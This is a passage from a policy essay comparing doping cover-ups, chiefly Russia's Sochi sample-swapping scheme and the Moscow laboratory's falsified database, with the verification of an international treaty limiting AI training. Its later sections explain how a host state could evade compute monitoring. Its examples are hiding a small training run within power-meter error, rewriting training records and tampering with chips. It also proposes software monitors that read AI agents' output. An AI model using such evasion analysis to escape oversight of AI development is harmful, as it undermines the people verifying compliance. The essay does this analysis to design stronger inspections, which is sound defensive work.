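An insider's report can end a violation only if the person knows what is happening, has a reason to talk, finds somebody with the power to act, is believed, and expects to have a life worth living afterwards. Armstrong's teammates knew what was happening, but for years they had little reason to speak. Betsy Andreu did speak, but too few people believed her. Stepanov went to the right organisation, but it referred him to a journalist.

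Testing helped meet the second of these conditions. Landis and Stepanova had both been caught before they talked. Someone who has lost a title or a career has less to lose by telling the truth, and may be angry that others got away with it. Tests that catch few dopers can therefore be more useful than the number of positive results suggests.

*Blowing the whistle on doping in sport through evidence-informed policy making* (Erickson, Backhouse and Patterson, 2019) reports on interviews and surveys of international-level athletes and coaches in Britain and the United States. Most felt responsible for reporting doping and said they would. But they didn't feel that their sport encouraged it, and they were unsure which organisations to trust or whether anyone acted on tips. Many were reluctant to end another athlete's career. In earlier research, Erickson had found that a person's relationship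 with the doper mattered more than any duty to an organisation. Survey answers are also a poor guide to whether people will report a friend.

WADA launched a reporting channel called Speak Up in 2017 and began building a team of six investigators, according to Swissinfo's *Russia doping report has ‘destabilised’ sports community*. An informant could sign an agreement with WADA that set out each side's obligations. WADA could impose a four-year ban for false information, as Sports Integrity Initiative reported. That may deter malicious reports, but it may also deter an honest athlete who is only fairly sure. Two years after the launch, Erickson and colleagues found that most of the athletes and coaches they surveyed hadn't heard of the programme. Only 24 of 141 national agencies had a channel of their own.

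People in sport still disagree about whether whistleblowers are protected. For *An Ethical Analysis of the Use of Intelligence and Investigations within Sports*, Cook (2024) interviewed 15 officials who investigate cheating and five representatives of athletes. The officials thought that people who reported were protected, but the representatives did not. Although the sample is small, the disagreement matters because athletes decide whether to come forward based on their own beliefs about protection.

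The United States went further with the Rodchenkov Anti-Doping Act of 2020. The act makes it a crime to conspire, even abroad, to dope athletes at major international competitions if American athletes and commercial interests are involved. Coaches, doctors and officials can face up to ten years in prison, but athletes are exempt. Because this is now a federal crime, people who report it can qualify for the protection federal law gives witnesses. WADA objected that the threat of prosecution might also frighten off insiders who had taken part themselves, as Rodchenkov had. Prosecutors can offer leniency, as USADA did, but a doctor in another country has to trust them to do it.

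### Whistleblowers in proposals for AI

Scher lists 28 measures that could help enforce a ban on frontier AI research. He sorts them into four groups by what they target and informally ranks each group by its benefits and drawbacks.

| Purpose | Measures | Ranked first | Others include |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find secret projects | 8 | Whistleblowers | Intelligence gathering, interviews, international search warrants, lie detectors, sting operations |
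| Monitor declared organisations | 12 | Automated review of their code | Resident auditors, monitoring of work devices, signed statements from staff |
| Check how declared chips are used | 5 | Review of training runs for new methods | Monitoring of what models are asked to do, lists of approved models |
| Stop dangerous tools and knowledge spreading | 3 | Preventing AI that can do AI research | Securing existing algorithms and data |

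Scher thinks whistleblowers and intelligence agencies would probably be the best means of finding a secret project. They would also be easy to start using, unlike most methods for checking chips. He proposes secure and anonymous channels, large rewards, and asylum that covers the informant's family. Rodchenkov's case shows why the family needs protection. Scher models the rewards on a programme at the American financial regulator, the SEC, which pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. But the SEC pays from fines on companies. If a government broke a treaty, there might be no fine to share, so the parties would have to pay into a fund beforehand.

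The doping cases make other items on the list look weaker. Scher suggests that five or more employees from different divisions could regularly sign a statement that no forbidden research was under way, though he concedes that this would not work against a highly competent adversary. Armstrong himself sought similar statements in August 2010, when he asked former teammates and others to sign affidavits that there had been no "systematic" doping on the team. Scher also proposes interviewing researchers, perhaps with an official from their own country overseeing the interview to prevent misconduct. A researcher would be no freer to talk in front of that official than a Russian athlete would be in front of someone from the sports ministry.

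Countries could follow up a tip with an international search warrant. Scher points to the treaty banning chemical weapons, which lets a member demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member's territory, and the other member can't refuse. No member has used this power, which suggests that governments hesitate to accuse one another formally even when the rules allow it.

Existing law covers much less. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, forbids frontier developers to punish certain employees who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. The largest developers must also run an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to the person who made a report. These updates address the complaint of athletes who never learn what became of their tips. But the protection covers only staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety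 incidents. An engineer who notices something wrong with a training run may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

The European Union's general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It protects contractors and former employees as well as current staff, and an employer who punishes someone after a report has to prove that the report wasn't the reason. The European Commission also runs a channel for anonymous reports. But the AI Act doesn't apply to systems built solely for military or national security purposes, so these rules would offer little to someone inside a secret defence project.

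In the US Senate, Chuck Grassley introduced a federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, in May 2025 with support from both parties. It would protect employees who report security flaws or serious dangers, even if the company has broken no law, and would stop employers from making them waive this protection. If the bill doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

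### Would anyone talk?

In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the treaty banning biological weapons, then secretly built a huge programme to make them. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) uses the case as a warning. The treaty had no inspectors, and it took defectors to expose the violation. The paper also cites Iran's secret nuclear programme, which an exiled opposition group revealed in 2002. Inspectors then went in and confirmed the breach.

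These precedents are encouraging, but the insiders came forward late. The first senior defector, Vladimir Pasechnik, reached Britain in 1989, 14 years after the treaty took effect, although by most estimates tens of thousands of people had worked in the programme. A delay that long would make a limit on AI almost useless.

The formula for random drug tests also gives a rough idea of how much the number of people matters. If *n* people know about a violation, and each has a probability *p* of reporting it in any year, then

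chance of at least one report in *t* years = 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*n* × *t*)

If *p* is one in a thousand, a project that 1,000 people know about has a 95% chance of producing a report within three years. The chance falls to 26% if 100 people know and 3% if ten do. A large training project therefore looks hard to keep secret, because it needs researchers, engineers, chip buyers and people to run the buildings.

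But *p* isn't fixed, and people in the same group don't decide independently. Armstrong's teammates stayed silent together and then confessed within a few months of one another. A government can also lower *p* by classifying the project, which would make telling a foreign inspector a serious crime, or by dividing the work so that most of the staff never learn how large the whole training run is. An engineer who thinks a rival country is also cheating may see the violation as self-defence, and would then be harder to recruit as an informant than a cyclist who only wants to keep his job.

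A private company can also use money to discourage insiders from talking. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. The company dropped the practice after the press reported it. That episode shows that AI researchers do sometimes talk, and they can usually find another employer, unlike a rider whom every team had been told to avoid. A commercial developer that broke a limit would probably be exposed fairly soon, but exposure seems much less likely for a national project under military secrecy.

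Automation could reduce *n* in both cases. Scher says that frontier companies are trying to automate the work of their engineers and researchers. People are still important to the process, but he expects the balance to shift substantially toward automation within several years. As long as someone still chooses each task and looks at the result, that person would know about a violation. If agents can later take over whole projects, a group of ten might do what used to take hundreds, and on the figures above, three years would probably pass without a report.

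The same automation could also help inspectors. Constant surveillance of human researchers raises serious legal and moral objections, but Scher expects fewer objections to monitoring AI systems. Inspectors could use software to read everything an agent writes and flag forbidden research. At a declared data centre, this might more than make up for the loss of human witnesses, because inspectors who control the logs don't have to rely on someone finding the courage, or being offered a reward, to come forward. But the monitoring works only on chips that inspectors know about. In a secret data centre, the violator would keep the logs and decide what the agents were trained to do and whom they could contact.

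## The Sochi Olympics of 2014: a state that ran the laboratory testing its own athletes

A violator can control the evidence without a secret site, as East Germany did with a laboratory that the International Olympic Committee had accredited. In October 1974 a commission of the ruling party secretly ordered that steroids be made part of athletes' training. Officials tried to destroy every copy of the order, but one survived in the files of the Stasi, the secret police. *Hormonal doping and androgenization of athletes* (Franke and Berendonk, 1997) used this and other secret documents to reconstruct the programme, which gave drugs to more than 2,000 international athletes a year and to many juniors. Swimmers started at 14 or younger, and adolescents were told the tablets were vitamins. After a star shot-putter tested positive in 1977, every athlete had to give a urine sample a few days before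 travelling to a competition with drug tests. The accredited laboratory, in the town of Kreischa, analysed the samples, and anyone still positive stayed at home. Under this system, which officials called "departure control", better drug detection lowered the risk that an athlete cleared to travel would test positive at the competition.

### Positive results that disappeared

Russia built a similar system after a poor showing at the 2010 Winter Olympics. In May 2016 WADA appointed Richard McLaren, a Canadian law professor, to investigate the claims of Grigory Rodchenkov, who had run the Moscow laboratory. *The Independent Person Report* (McLaren, 2016) describes how the laboratory made positive results disappear.

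A laboratory that finds a suspicious substance in its first screen of an A sample should run a second analysis to confirm it and then report the result. From late 2011, the Moscow laboratory instead sent such findings to the Ministry of Sport, together with the athlete's name, which a laboratory isn't supposed to know. The deputy minister, Yuri Nagornykh, decided whether to "save" or "quarantine" the athlete. If he chose "save", the laboratory entered a negative result in WADA's database and changed its own records to match. *The Independent Person 2nd Report* (McLaren, 2016) counted more than 500 positive screens that the laboratory had reported as negative.

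Emails and spreadsheets show how routine this became. In October 2013 an official saved four cyclists with EPO in their urine and quarantined a French kickboxer. At the World University Games in Kazan that summer, the laboratory listed 17 Russians with positive screens, eight of whom won medals, and the ministry saved them all. A laboratory that still reported some positives would have looked normal from outside.

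The ministry also had athletes tested before big events to make sure they would pass. Before the London Olympics of 2012, some gave samples every week, and the laboratory tracked each drug's level as it fell. London's testers found no drugs in any Russian athlete during the Games, and the Russian team won 82 medals.

Rodchenkov was unusually well placed to help. In 2012 he and a colleague published a method for finding long-lasting traces of steroids, which other laboratories welcomed. He was also an informant for the FSB, Russia's security service. He used his knowledge of foreign laboratories to design a mixture of three steroids that left the body quickly. WADA's accreditation had established his competence as a chemist, but it couldn't guarantee that he would use his skill to catch doping.

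### The hole in the wall

Foreign experts worked in the laboratory at the Sochi Olympics, so erasing results there was too risky. The urine itself had to be clean, which meant opening bottles designed to prevent unauthorised opening. According to *Defeating a Tamper-Proof Bottle* (Schneier, 2016), metal teeth lock the cap of the B bottle in place. The manufacturer, Berlinger, sold a machine for about $2,000 that opens the bottle by cracking the cap in half, and said that any unauthorised attempt would destroy the bottle or leave visible traces.

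Months before the Games, athletes on a protected list gave urine for the swap while they were off drugs. An organisation under the Ministry of Sport stored it in freezers, and the FSB later moved it to an FSB building next to the Sochi laboratory. Code numbers were supposed to keep the samples anonymous, but each protected athlete photographed the form with the number on it and sent the picture to an official.

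At night, after the foreign experts had left, an employee passed the athlete's A and B bottles through a hole in the wall to a room outside the secure area. An FSB officer posing as a maintenance engineer took the B bottle away and brought it back open. Rodchenkov's team poured out the urine, added salt or water to the athlete's clean urine so that its density matched the figure on the form, and refilled both bottles with it. Then the bottles went back through the hole. Because nobody had to use the nearby fire exit, the swap did not trigger its alarm and camera.

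### Scratches, salt and DNA

This account came mainly from Rodchenkov. McLaren judged him reliable, partly because the United States could have deported him for lying. But much still depended on physical tests, because no witness had seen the caps come off, McLaren interviewed nobody living in Russia for the first report, and he never obtained data from the Moscow laboratory's server.

An expert in tool marks first showed that someone could remove the cap from an unused Sochi bottle and screw it back on. The bottle looked intact to the untrained eye, but a microscope revealed scratches inside the cap. One of McLaren's main findings is that, of 44 Sochi samples examined, those of 12 medal winners had such marks. A later chapter of the same report gives a larger total of 96 bottles from protected athletes, all with marks. The expert also found marks on 18 of 21 Paralympic bottles, and leaked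 residue hid the inside of the other three caps.

Six of the Sochi samples contained more salt than a healthy person's urine can, and two contained too little. DNA tests found nothing unusual in the samples of athletes on the original list, which fits Rodchenkov's claim that they had supplied their own clean urine. The women's ice hockey team joined the list late, and Rodchenkov had worried that the lab had no clean urine stored for them. Samples from two of the players contained male DNA. This result is the hardest to explain innocently, because both players' bottles also had scratched caps and one player's samples had impossible salt levels.

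McLaren concluded that more than 1,000 Russian athletes had taken part in the cover-up or benefited from it. He passed on evidence about 695 of them, and about 19 foreign athletes, but didn't assess whether it was enough to convict any individual. Individual guilt proved much harder to establish. In 2018 the Court of Arbitration for Sport cleared 28 athletes whom the International Olympic Committee had banned over Sochi, because it found the evidence against them insufficient. Inspectors of an AI treaty could face the same problem if they had good evidence that a government was cheating but couldn't show which company or training run was involved.

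### How the scheme adapted

McLaren describes a pattern in which WADA acted and the Russian programme reacted.

| What WADA did | How the programme adapted |
|---|---|
| From January 2012, required laboratories to enter every result in its database | The Moscow laboratory entered false negatives |
| In September 2012, asked for 67 stored samples | Rodchenkov tampered with A samples, and finding a way to open B bottles became urgent |
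| Showed by that request that it could seize numbered official bottles | Tests before events moved to soft-drink and baby bottles in 2013 |
| From January 2014, required a steroid profile for every sample | The laboratory falsified profiles or left them blank, and chose clean urine with a matching profile |
| In December 2014, sent inspectors to Moscow without announcing the visit | Staff swapped or destroyed samples before they arrived |

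The 67 samples came from tests that WADA had ordered in Russia before the London Olympics. When WADA asked the Moscow laboratory to send them to Lausanne, Rodchenkov knew that ten contained banned drugs. The FSB couldn't yet open B bottles, so he replaced or diluted the urine in only the A bottles. Lausanne therefore received ten pairs of bottles in which the A and B samples didn't match.

One of the ten athletes, the discus thrower Darya Pishchalnikova, tested positive anyway, because Rodchenkov had no clean urine from her. In December 2012 she wrote to WADA that someone had swapped the A samples, and asked it to test all the B samples. WADA did not, and in March 2013 the Lausanne laboratory destroyed the samples, although WADA had told it to keep them. The laboratory blamed an administrative misunderstanding, but WADA's earlier commission on Russia did not accept that explanation. Ten more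 analyses might have exposed the scheme about a year before Sochi. The Russian state could not have prevented them, because the bottles were already in Switzerland.

The visit of December 2014 followed the German television film about Russian athletics. WADA first told the laboratory to keep all its recent samples, without mentioning a visit. But the inspectors needed visas, and on 11 December the ministry warned Rodchenkov that they were coming. An FSB team opened bottles the next day, before the inspectors arrived on the 17th.

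Rodchenkov had listed 37 dirty samples, and WADA took away 26 of them. The expert later found tool marks on 25 of the 26 caps. Rodchenkov had said nobody opened the remaining bottle, which the expert didn't know when he found it unmarked. The laboratory had also run short of clean urine from the right athletes and had used other people's, sometimes mixing urine from two of them. DNA in at least eight samples didn't match the athlete or came from more than one person. The cheats had six days' warning of the visit but still had to work fast, and they left better evidence than they had at Sochi.

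The new controls did make cheating harder, though the table might suggest they were useless. In 2012 an employee could save an athlete by typing in a false result. By 2014 the laboratory needed a catalogue of frozen urine, consistent steroid profiles, and a monthly visit from the FSB. The team opened only 5 to 20 bottles a month, mostly for prominent athletes. Organising this also produced emails and spreadsheets that later served as evidence.

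### Denial and a shorter ban

Russian officials and athletes denied the charges when they first appeared, according to Matthew Bunn's *ICYMI*, a post for Harvard's Belfer Center. After McLaren's first report, Russia suspended Nagornykh and two other officials and later dismissed them. McLaren treats this as implicit confirmation of his findings, but it is weak confirmation because a government may also dismiss officials to limit its embarrassment.

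WADA announced a four-year ban on Russia in December 2019, after the country's anti-doping agency failed to provide authentic data from the Moscow laboratory. A year later the Court of Arbitration for Sport, in *CAS 2020/O/6689 World Anti-Doping Agency v. Russian Anti-Doping Agency* (2020), agreed that the Russian agency had broken the rules but halved the ban to two years. The shorter ban still covered the Tokyo Olympics and the 2022 football World Cup, RFE/RL reported. Russians could compete as neutrals, and the judges cited proportionality and a need to "encourage the next generation of Russian athletes", according to Firstpost. They added that their decision did not validate the conduct of the Russian authorities.

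The judges were reasonably concerned that a long ban would punish young athletes who had nothing to do with Sochi. But the shorter ban reduced the state's penalty for obstruction. Sanctions for breaking an AI treaty would raise the same difficulty if they punished companies and researchers who had followed the rules.

### What the inspected party controlled

The Moscow laboratory had good equipment and expert staff, but it was not independent of the people it was supposed to catch. The state controlled the samples, the building and the records, and it could tell when inspectors were coming because it issued their visas.

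Safeguards that looked separate therefore failed together. The B sample is meant to check the A sample, but at Sochi both bottles were in the same building, and the same team could refill both in one night. The database was accurate only if the laboratory entered true results. The anonymous numbers no longer hid athletes' identities once the athletes passed them on.

An example with invented figures shows how much this matters. Suppose inspectors have three safeguards, and each misses a violation 10% of the time. If the three fail independently, all of them miss it with a probability of 0.1³, or one in a thousand. Now suppose there is also a 20% chance that the host can corrupt all three at once. Then

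chance that the violation escapes = 0.2 + (0.8 × 0.1³) ≈ 0.2

A fourth safeguard under the host's control would make almost no difference. Moving one of the three out of the host's control would cut the chance of a violation going undetected to about 2%, because the violation would also have to escape that safeguard. Sports authorities could have done this by sending every B bottle abroad on the day of the test, though this would have required a lot of shipping.

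### No seal is tamper-proof

Bunn, who studies nuclear security, thought nobody should have been surprised about the bottles. Seven years earlier, researchers had easily defeated all 23 supposedly tamper-resistant urine collection products they examined. Another study covered 120 types of seal in common commercial and government use. The researchers defeated all 120 with materials from any hardware store, in an average of about five minutes each, although working out a method took much longer.

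These results are less hopeless than they sound, because the researchers counted a seal as defeated if the inspection procedure then in use would have missed the tampering. Bunn notes that seals and procedures have improved since. At Sochi the tampering left scratches that a microscope could find, but nobody examined the caps that closely until Rodchenkov talked, two years after the Games. A seal needs an inspector who knows what tampering looks like and routinely checks for it. More broadly, Bunn advises designing security so that other layers still work after one fails.

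*Beating the Auditors* (2023), a technical report from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, likens anti-doping agencies to the inspectors of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Both look for misuse of facilities and use scheduled and random checks to catch or deter cheats. The report looks for what the Russian scheme, Lance Armstrong's team and Iraq's attempt to undermine nuclear safeguards in the 1980s had in common, including the mistakes that exposed them. It also notes that Russia won 33 medals at Sochi before disqualifications, compared with 15 at the previous Winter Olympics. Doping can't explain the whole increase, because countries usually do better when they host.

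The comparison is closest in the Russian case, where a government did the cheating. But WADA relied on a national laboratory to test and store samples, whereas nuclear inspectors answer to an international agency and can take samples out of the country for analysis. A treaty on AI would therefore do better to copy nuclear inspection than doping control as it stood in 2014.

### A host that wants its developer to win

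Under an AI treaty, the government hosting the data centre would be in the position of Russia's sports ministry. It would have reasons to want its own developer to succeed. It would control the roads, the electricity supply and the visas, and it might also own the chips. It could pressure the staff or place its own people among them.

National AI institutes could become a particular weakness. Governments will probably want their own experts on the inspection teams, and those experts will learn which kinds of training the inspectors can recognise. Rodchenkov's career suggests that this knowledge is just as useful for evading inspectors. An institute that tested a developer's records before the inspectors saw them would be doing what the Moscow laboratory did when it tested athletes before they left for competitions abroad.

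Researchers have proposed several defences. Inspectors could work at the data centre and install cameras, and could also take measurements from outside the chips, such as electricity use. Manufacturers could build security into the chips. The rival governments could jointly supply or approve the monitoring equipment. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) reviewed 20 of these and related mechanisms and rated how close each is to use. The table gives the most relevant ratings.

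| Mechanism | Rating |
|---|---|
| Physical inspection of data centres | Deployable now |
| Metering a site's electricity | Deployable now for rough estimates, but not yet to identify AI training |
| Software that recognises AI training from patterns of power and network use | Deployable now if the operator cooperates, but not yet against evasion |
| Proof that a model came from the declared training | Needs research and development |
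| A counter on the chip that records FLOP | Needs research and development |
| A "guarantee processor", a second chip in a sealed casing that checks everything entering or leaving the AI chip | Needs research and development |
| A lock that lets a large training run start only if several governments approve | Speculative |

The defences that would require the least trust in the host are mostly the least developed. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need between 18 months and four years to develop the on-chip mechanisms, and another four years would pass before enough of the new chips were in use. If work had started when the study appeared in April 2026, the new chips would be widespread between late 2031 and 2034. Ansari thinks the few companies and countries now making advanced chips could lose their hold on the market between about 2032 and 2036, after which it would be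 much harder to make everyone adopt the new designs.

These ratings are one researcher's reading of the published literature, and chip companies or intelligence agencies may be further ahead than they have disclosed. "Deployable now" refers only to the technology. Inspectors could walk through a data centre without any new invention, but the host has to let them in, and Ansari notes that the IAEA also works with the consent of the countries it inspects.

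### Which defences would survive

Inspection would work best against a hostile host if inspectors were always on site. At Sochi, the sample swapping began after the foreign experts went home in the evening. A permanent team working in shifts would cover those hours, and visas issued years in advance would stop the host from learning about each visit through its consulates. The host could still delay inspectors at the gate or restrict where they went, but they would know it was doing so, whereas WADA still believed its visit was a secret for days after the ministry phoned Rodchenkov about it.

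Cameras help as long as inspectors own them, receive the pictures directly and have examined the whole room, including the walls. The camera at the fire exit in Sochi would have recorded anyone who opened the door. It didn't record the swap because the people who designed the building's security were on the same side as the people who planned the swap.

Electricity use is harder to hide than a training record, because chips can't run without power. An H100 draws up to about 700 watts, so the run of 10²⁶ FLOP discussed earlier, with nearly 12,000 chips over a hundred days, would need about 8.4 megawatts for the chips alone. That is about 8% of the consumption of a data centre that uses 100 megawatts. But a hundred-day run just over the draft treaty's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP needs only about 120 chips and 84 kilowatts, less than 0.1% of the site's consumption. A 1% error in the meter would be more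 than ten times that load, enough to hide the run.

A more basic limit of metering is that it shows how much electricity a site uses but not what the site uses it for. A climate simulation can draw as much power as an AI training run, and Ansari found no published figures on how often power-based detection would raise a false alarm. In cooperative settings, software has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power and network use, but researchers have not systematically tested it against a hostile host who tries to disguise the work. An inspector's own meter could therefore help to set a ceiling on a site's total computing, provided the site had no second power supply, but it couldn't verify what the site did below that ceiling.

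Training records would be safer if the host couldn't secretly revise them. In one proposal that Ansari reviews, software on each chip regularly saves a snapshot of the model and calculates a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the snapshot. The chip could send the hash abroad at once. This is like shipping every B bottle out of the country on the day of the test, except that a hash costs almost nothing to send and reveals practically nothing about the model. If the host later rewrote the record, its hash would no longer match the one sent abroad. However, a hash can't show that the original snapshot was genuine, so the method depends on the security of the chip that made it.

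That security would have to hold against the chip's owner. The protections in today's chips mainly keep one cloud customer from seeing another's data and do not stop someone with physical access from attacking the chip. A government could buy extra chips and practise on them for as long as it liked. The FSB likewise began working on the bottle caps as early as 2011, succeeded by February 2013, and could then open them night after night at Sochi.

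Ansari argues that even a state with specialised laboratories couldn't attack thousands of chips one by one. This seems right as long as each attack is slow. If each chip took an expert a working day, 12,000 chips would take about 50 years of work. But if the state found a method as quick as the average one in Bunn's study of seals, about five minutes per chip, one technician could alter all 12,000 in 1,000 hours, or about half a year's work. The defence therefore depends on nobody finding such a shortcut, and chip designers can make one less likely but can't rule it out.

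For this reason Ansari's standard is that tampering by a state should leave evidence that inspectors can find later, as in nuclear safeguards, not that tampering should be impossible. Inspectors wouldn't have to examine every chip, because random sampling works here as it does for forbidden training runs. But they would have to take the sampled chips to a laboratory outside the host's control and examine them from the start as closely as McLaren's investigation examined the sample bottles, without waiting for an informant to tell them where to look.

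Ansari sees a more serious danger in a state corrupting a chip's design or manufacture, so that every copy has the same hidden flaw. Each side in a treaty would have reason to fear this from the other. The United States wouldn't trust a monitoring device made in China, and China would suspect that an American one was spying on its models.

The governments could try to deal with this mutual suspicion by using equipment from both sides. Each could put its own meter on the same cable, and inspectors could investigate whenever the readings disagreed. A host could falsify its own meter, but to keep the readings matched it would also have to break into its rival's. The governments could also build a device from a published design that either could audit, make many more copies than they needed, and let each side choose some at random to take apart. These methods look like the most promising answer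 to a hostile host, at least for simple instruments such as power meters. A guarantee processor is far more complicated, and a flaw in one could be much harder to find by taking it apart.

None of these defences works if the host stops cooperating. After McLaren's investigation, more than 300 samples he wanted tested were still in Moscow, because Russian criminal investigators had sealed the store and would not release them. A government could similarly block access to a data centre by opening a criminal inquiry or declaring the site a military secret. It might have an honest reason, such as protecting a model from theft, so a refusal wouldn't prove it had broken the limit.

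The doping Code avoids this argument with athletes by making refusal a violation in itself, unless there is a compelling justification. An AI treaty could adopt the same rule and require access within hours, so that inspectors wouldn't have to prove what had happened inside the site. The other governments would still have to decide how to respond, but they would know about the refusal the same day.

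## The retests of Beijing and London samples: proof that arrives years late

Inspectors who miss a violation can sometimes prove it years later, if they have kept the evidence where the violator can't reach it. The International Olympic Committee (IOC) has stored athletes' samples from every Games since Athens 2004, according to its *Olympic Games Re-Analysis Programme*. Laboratories later retested thousands of samples from Beijing 2008 and London 2012, which uncovered 138 violations missed during the Games.

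A stored sample can lead to a sanction only if an organisation brings a case within the limitation period. This period was eight years for the Beijing and London Games and is ten years for samples from 2015 onwards, according to the International Testing Agency's *Re-Analysis Program Olympic Games London 2012* (2022).

### Steroid traces that last

A laboratory did the first retest within six months of the Beijing Games, checking the blood samples for CERA, the long-acting form of EPO whose maker had helped the testers. The IOC (2017) lists five athletes it sanctioned as a result. One was Rashid Ramzi, who had won the men's 1500 metres.

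Steroid use took longer to detect. The body turns steroids into compounds called metabolites, which it excretes in urine. Athletes could pass the tests of the time by stopping the drug early enough for the known metabolites to clear. Chemists then discovered other metabolites that keep appearing in urine for much longer after the last dose, so a sample that had passed in 2008 could fail in 2016.

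*Analysis of Anti-Doping Rule Violations that have impacted medal results*, by Kolliari-Turner, Lima and colleagues, counted 142 athletes whose stored samples from Athens, Beijing or London led to a violation. Of these athletes, 90% had steroid metabolites in their samples. Two drugs, stanozolol and dehydrochloromethyltestosterone (DHCMT), made up 79% of the substances the laboratories found. East Germany had given DHCMT to its athletes decades earlier, and the method Grigory Rodchenkov helped publish in 2012 detects the drug's long-lasting metabolites. The retests found DHCMT 100 times. Russia had more violations than any other country.

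The table combines these counts with the violations during each Games, which come from the IOC's *Anti-doping rule violations during or after the Games* (2019).

| | Beijing 2008 | London 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Tests at the Games | 4,800 | 5,000 |
| Violations found during the Games | 7 | 9 |
| Samples retested later | 1,053 | 2,727 |
| Violations found by retesting | 65 | 73 |
| Medals affected by retesting | 43 | 31 |

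Retesting produced one violation for every 16 Beijing samples and one for every 37 London samples, compared with fewer than one in 500 tests during the Games. These rates don't show how common doping was, because officials chose samples from sports, countries and athletes they considered high-risk. London's lower rate may only mean that officials also retested many samples from athletes they suspected less.

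The IOC withdrew 31 London medals but reallocated 46, because disqualifying a winner can give new medals to the athletes who finished second, third and fourth. Weightlifting was the sport most affected. *Doping practices in international weightlifting* (Kolliari-Turner, Oliver and colleagues, 2021) found that 61 lifters from the Beijing and London Games had failed retests, 34 of them medallists. In two London events all three medallists failed. One was the men's 94-kilogram class, in which eight lifters failed, including six of the original top ten.

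A bottle holds a limited amount of urine, and each analysis uses some of it. The IOC therefore preferred to wait for a new test or for the end of the eight years, unless it had intelligence that justified an earlier retest. Waiting gave scientists more time to develop tests but delayed the results. When an athlete lost a medal because of a retest, the announcement came an average of 6.8 years after the Games.

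### Why the 1999 Tour de France samples led to no bans

Testing old urine can also produce a convincing result that nobody can use. When riders gave samples at the 1999 Tour de France, no laboratory had a working test for EPO. The French anti-doping laboratory later analysed leftover urine from the race while researching the test, and found EPO in several samples. The bottles carried only code numbers, but in August 2005 the newspaper L'Équipe matched numbers to doping control forms and reported that six of the positive samples were Lance Armstrong's. He denied using the drug.

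Cycling's rules required a second bottle to confirm a positive result. The laboratory had used up the A samples in 1999, so only the B samples were left. The researchers were also working on a scientific question and hadn't followed all the steps that a disciplinary case needs, such as letting the rider have the result checked. In 2006 a Dutch lawyer hired by the UCI criticised the laboratory and cleared Armstrong, but WADA rejected his report. The results became useful only in 2012, as support for the testimony of Armstrong's teammates.

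When a bottle is missing, the current Code lets a laboratory split one stored sample in two and use the second part to confirm the result.

### Two versions of a database

The evidence in Operation LIMS, WADA's investigation of the Moscow laboratory, was mostly data. LIMS is the laboratory information management system, the database where the laboratory tracked samples and results. A whistleblower gave WADA a copy of the database as it stood in 2015. The laboratory's own version, which WADA obtained in 2019, had signs of deliberate alterations and deletions, according to the Athletics Integrity Unit's *Howman* (2026).

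The older version of the data showed findings that the laboratory had hidden by reporting them as negative. Comparing it with the newer version showed which findings somebody still wanted to hide four years later. SwimSwam's *Seven Russian Aquatic Athletes Among More than 300 Sanctioned* connects the manipulated and deleted data to many cases.

WADA closed the operation in April 2026 with 302 sanctions against 291 athletes in 22 sports, according to Nair's *Doping-Russian doping investigation hits milestone with over 300 sanctions, says WADA*. Four other cases awaited final judgment. WADA's president, Witold Bańka, used the result to defend the unpopular 2018 decision to reinstate Russia's anti-doping agency on strict conditions. That decision had given investigators access to 24 terabytes of data. He has a point, because Russia could have dismissed a leaked copy as a forgery if WADA had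 nothing to compare it with. But without the leaked copy, WADA might have accepted much of the altered data as genuine.

The International Testing Agency's *The ITA acknowledges the CAS ADD decision sanctioning four rowers* shows how slow such a case can be. Four Russian rowers gave samples containing three steroids in June and July 2014. The agency charged them in April 2021, the Court of Arbitration for Sport decided the case in April 2026, and the agency announced the decision on 27 November. Three of the rowers received bans of two years and three months, which the court counted from 2021, so the bans had expired almost three years before it imposed them. All four lost their results from mid-2014 to the end of 2015, which was the fourth rower's only penalty.

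### What late proof achieved

Late proof has greatly changed the record of who won. Of the 134 medal-winning performances at Summer Games from 1968 to 2012 that Kolliari-Turner and colleagues linked to doping, officials identified only 26% at the time and another 57% through retests.

The new results aren't always final either. The Russian runner Tatyana Tomashova finished fourth in the women's 1500 metres in London and moved up to a medal in 2018, after two runners ahead of her lost their places for doping. She lost the medal when the Moscow database showed that she had doped too. Without the retests, the wrong results would have looked final. Critics are therefore too harsh when they argue that a sport whose results can keep changing for ten years produces "meaningless spectacles", since spectators can't know who has won.

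The clean athletes get back less than they lost. One received his Olympic gold medal nine years late, from an official in an airport food court. Since 2018 athletes have been able to choose a better setting, such as a ceremony at the next Games. But nobody can give them the income an Olympic medal would have brought in the meantime, and dishonest winners usually keep what they earned from theirs.

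It is hard to tell how much the threat of a retest deters doping. Athletes had known since 2004 that samples were stored, and since 2009 about the CERA cases, yet 28 London medallists failed retests. Some researchers conclude that the deterrent effect is limited. But the count of failed retests leaves out anyone who stayed clean from fear, and athletes in 2012 may not have known how long the new metabolites would remain detectable. Retests of samples from Rio 2016 had produced only ten positives when *Institutional initiatives of the International Olympic Committee’s anti-doping policies* went to press, compared with six during the Games. Perhaps fewer athletes took the risk, or perhaps chemists haven't found another method as productive as the one for steroids.

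### What an AI developer could store

A developer could keep the versions of a model that it saves during training, along with the code, the training data and logs of what each chip did. Inspectors wouldn't have to ration their tests, because examining these files doesn't use them up. Storage is also cheap. A model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, a twelfth as much as the data from the Moscow laboratory.

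The difficulty is where to keep the files. If the developer keeps them, it can alter them, as somebody in Moscow did. If inspectors keep them, they could run the model themselves or have it stolen. A cryptographic commitment can address both problems. The developer keeps the record and gives the inspectors only a short code, like the hashes that chips could send abroad.

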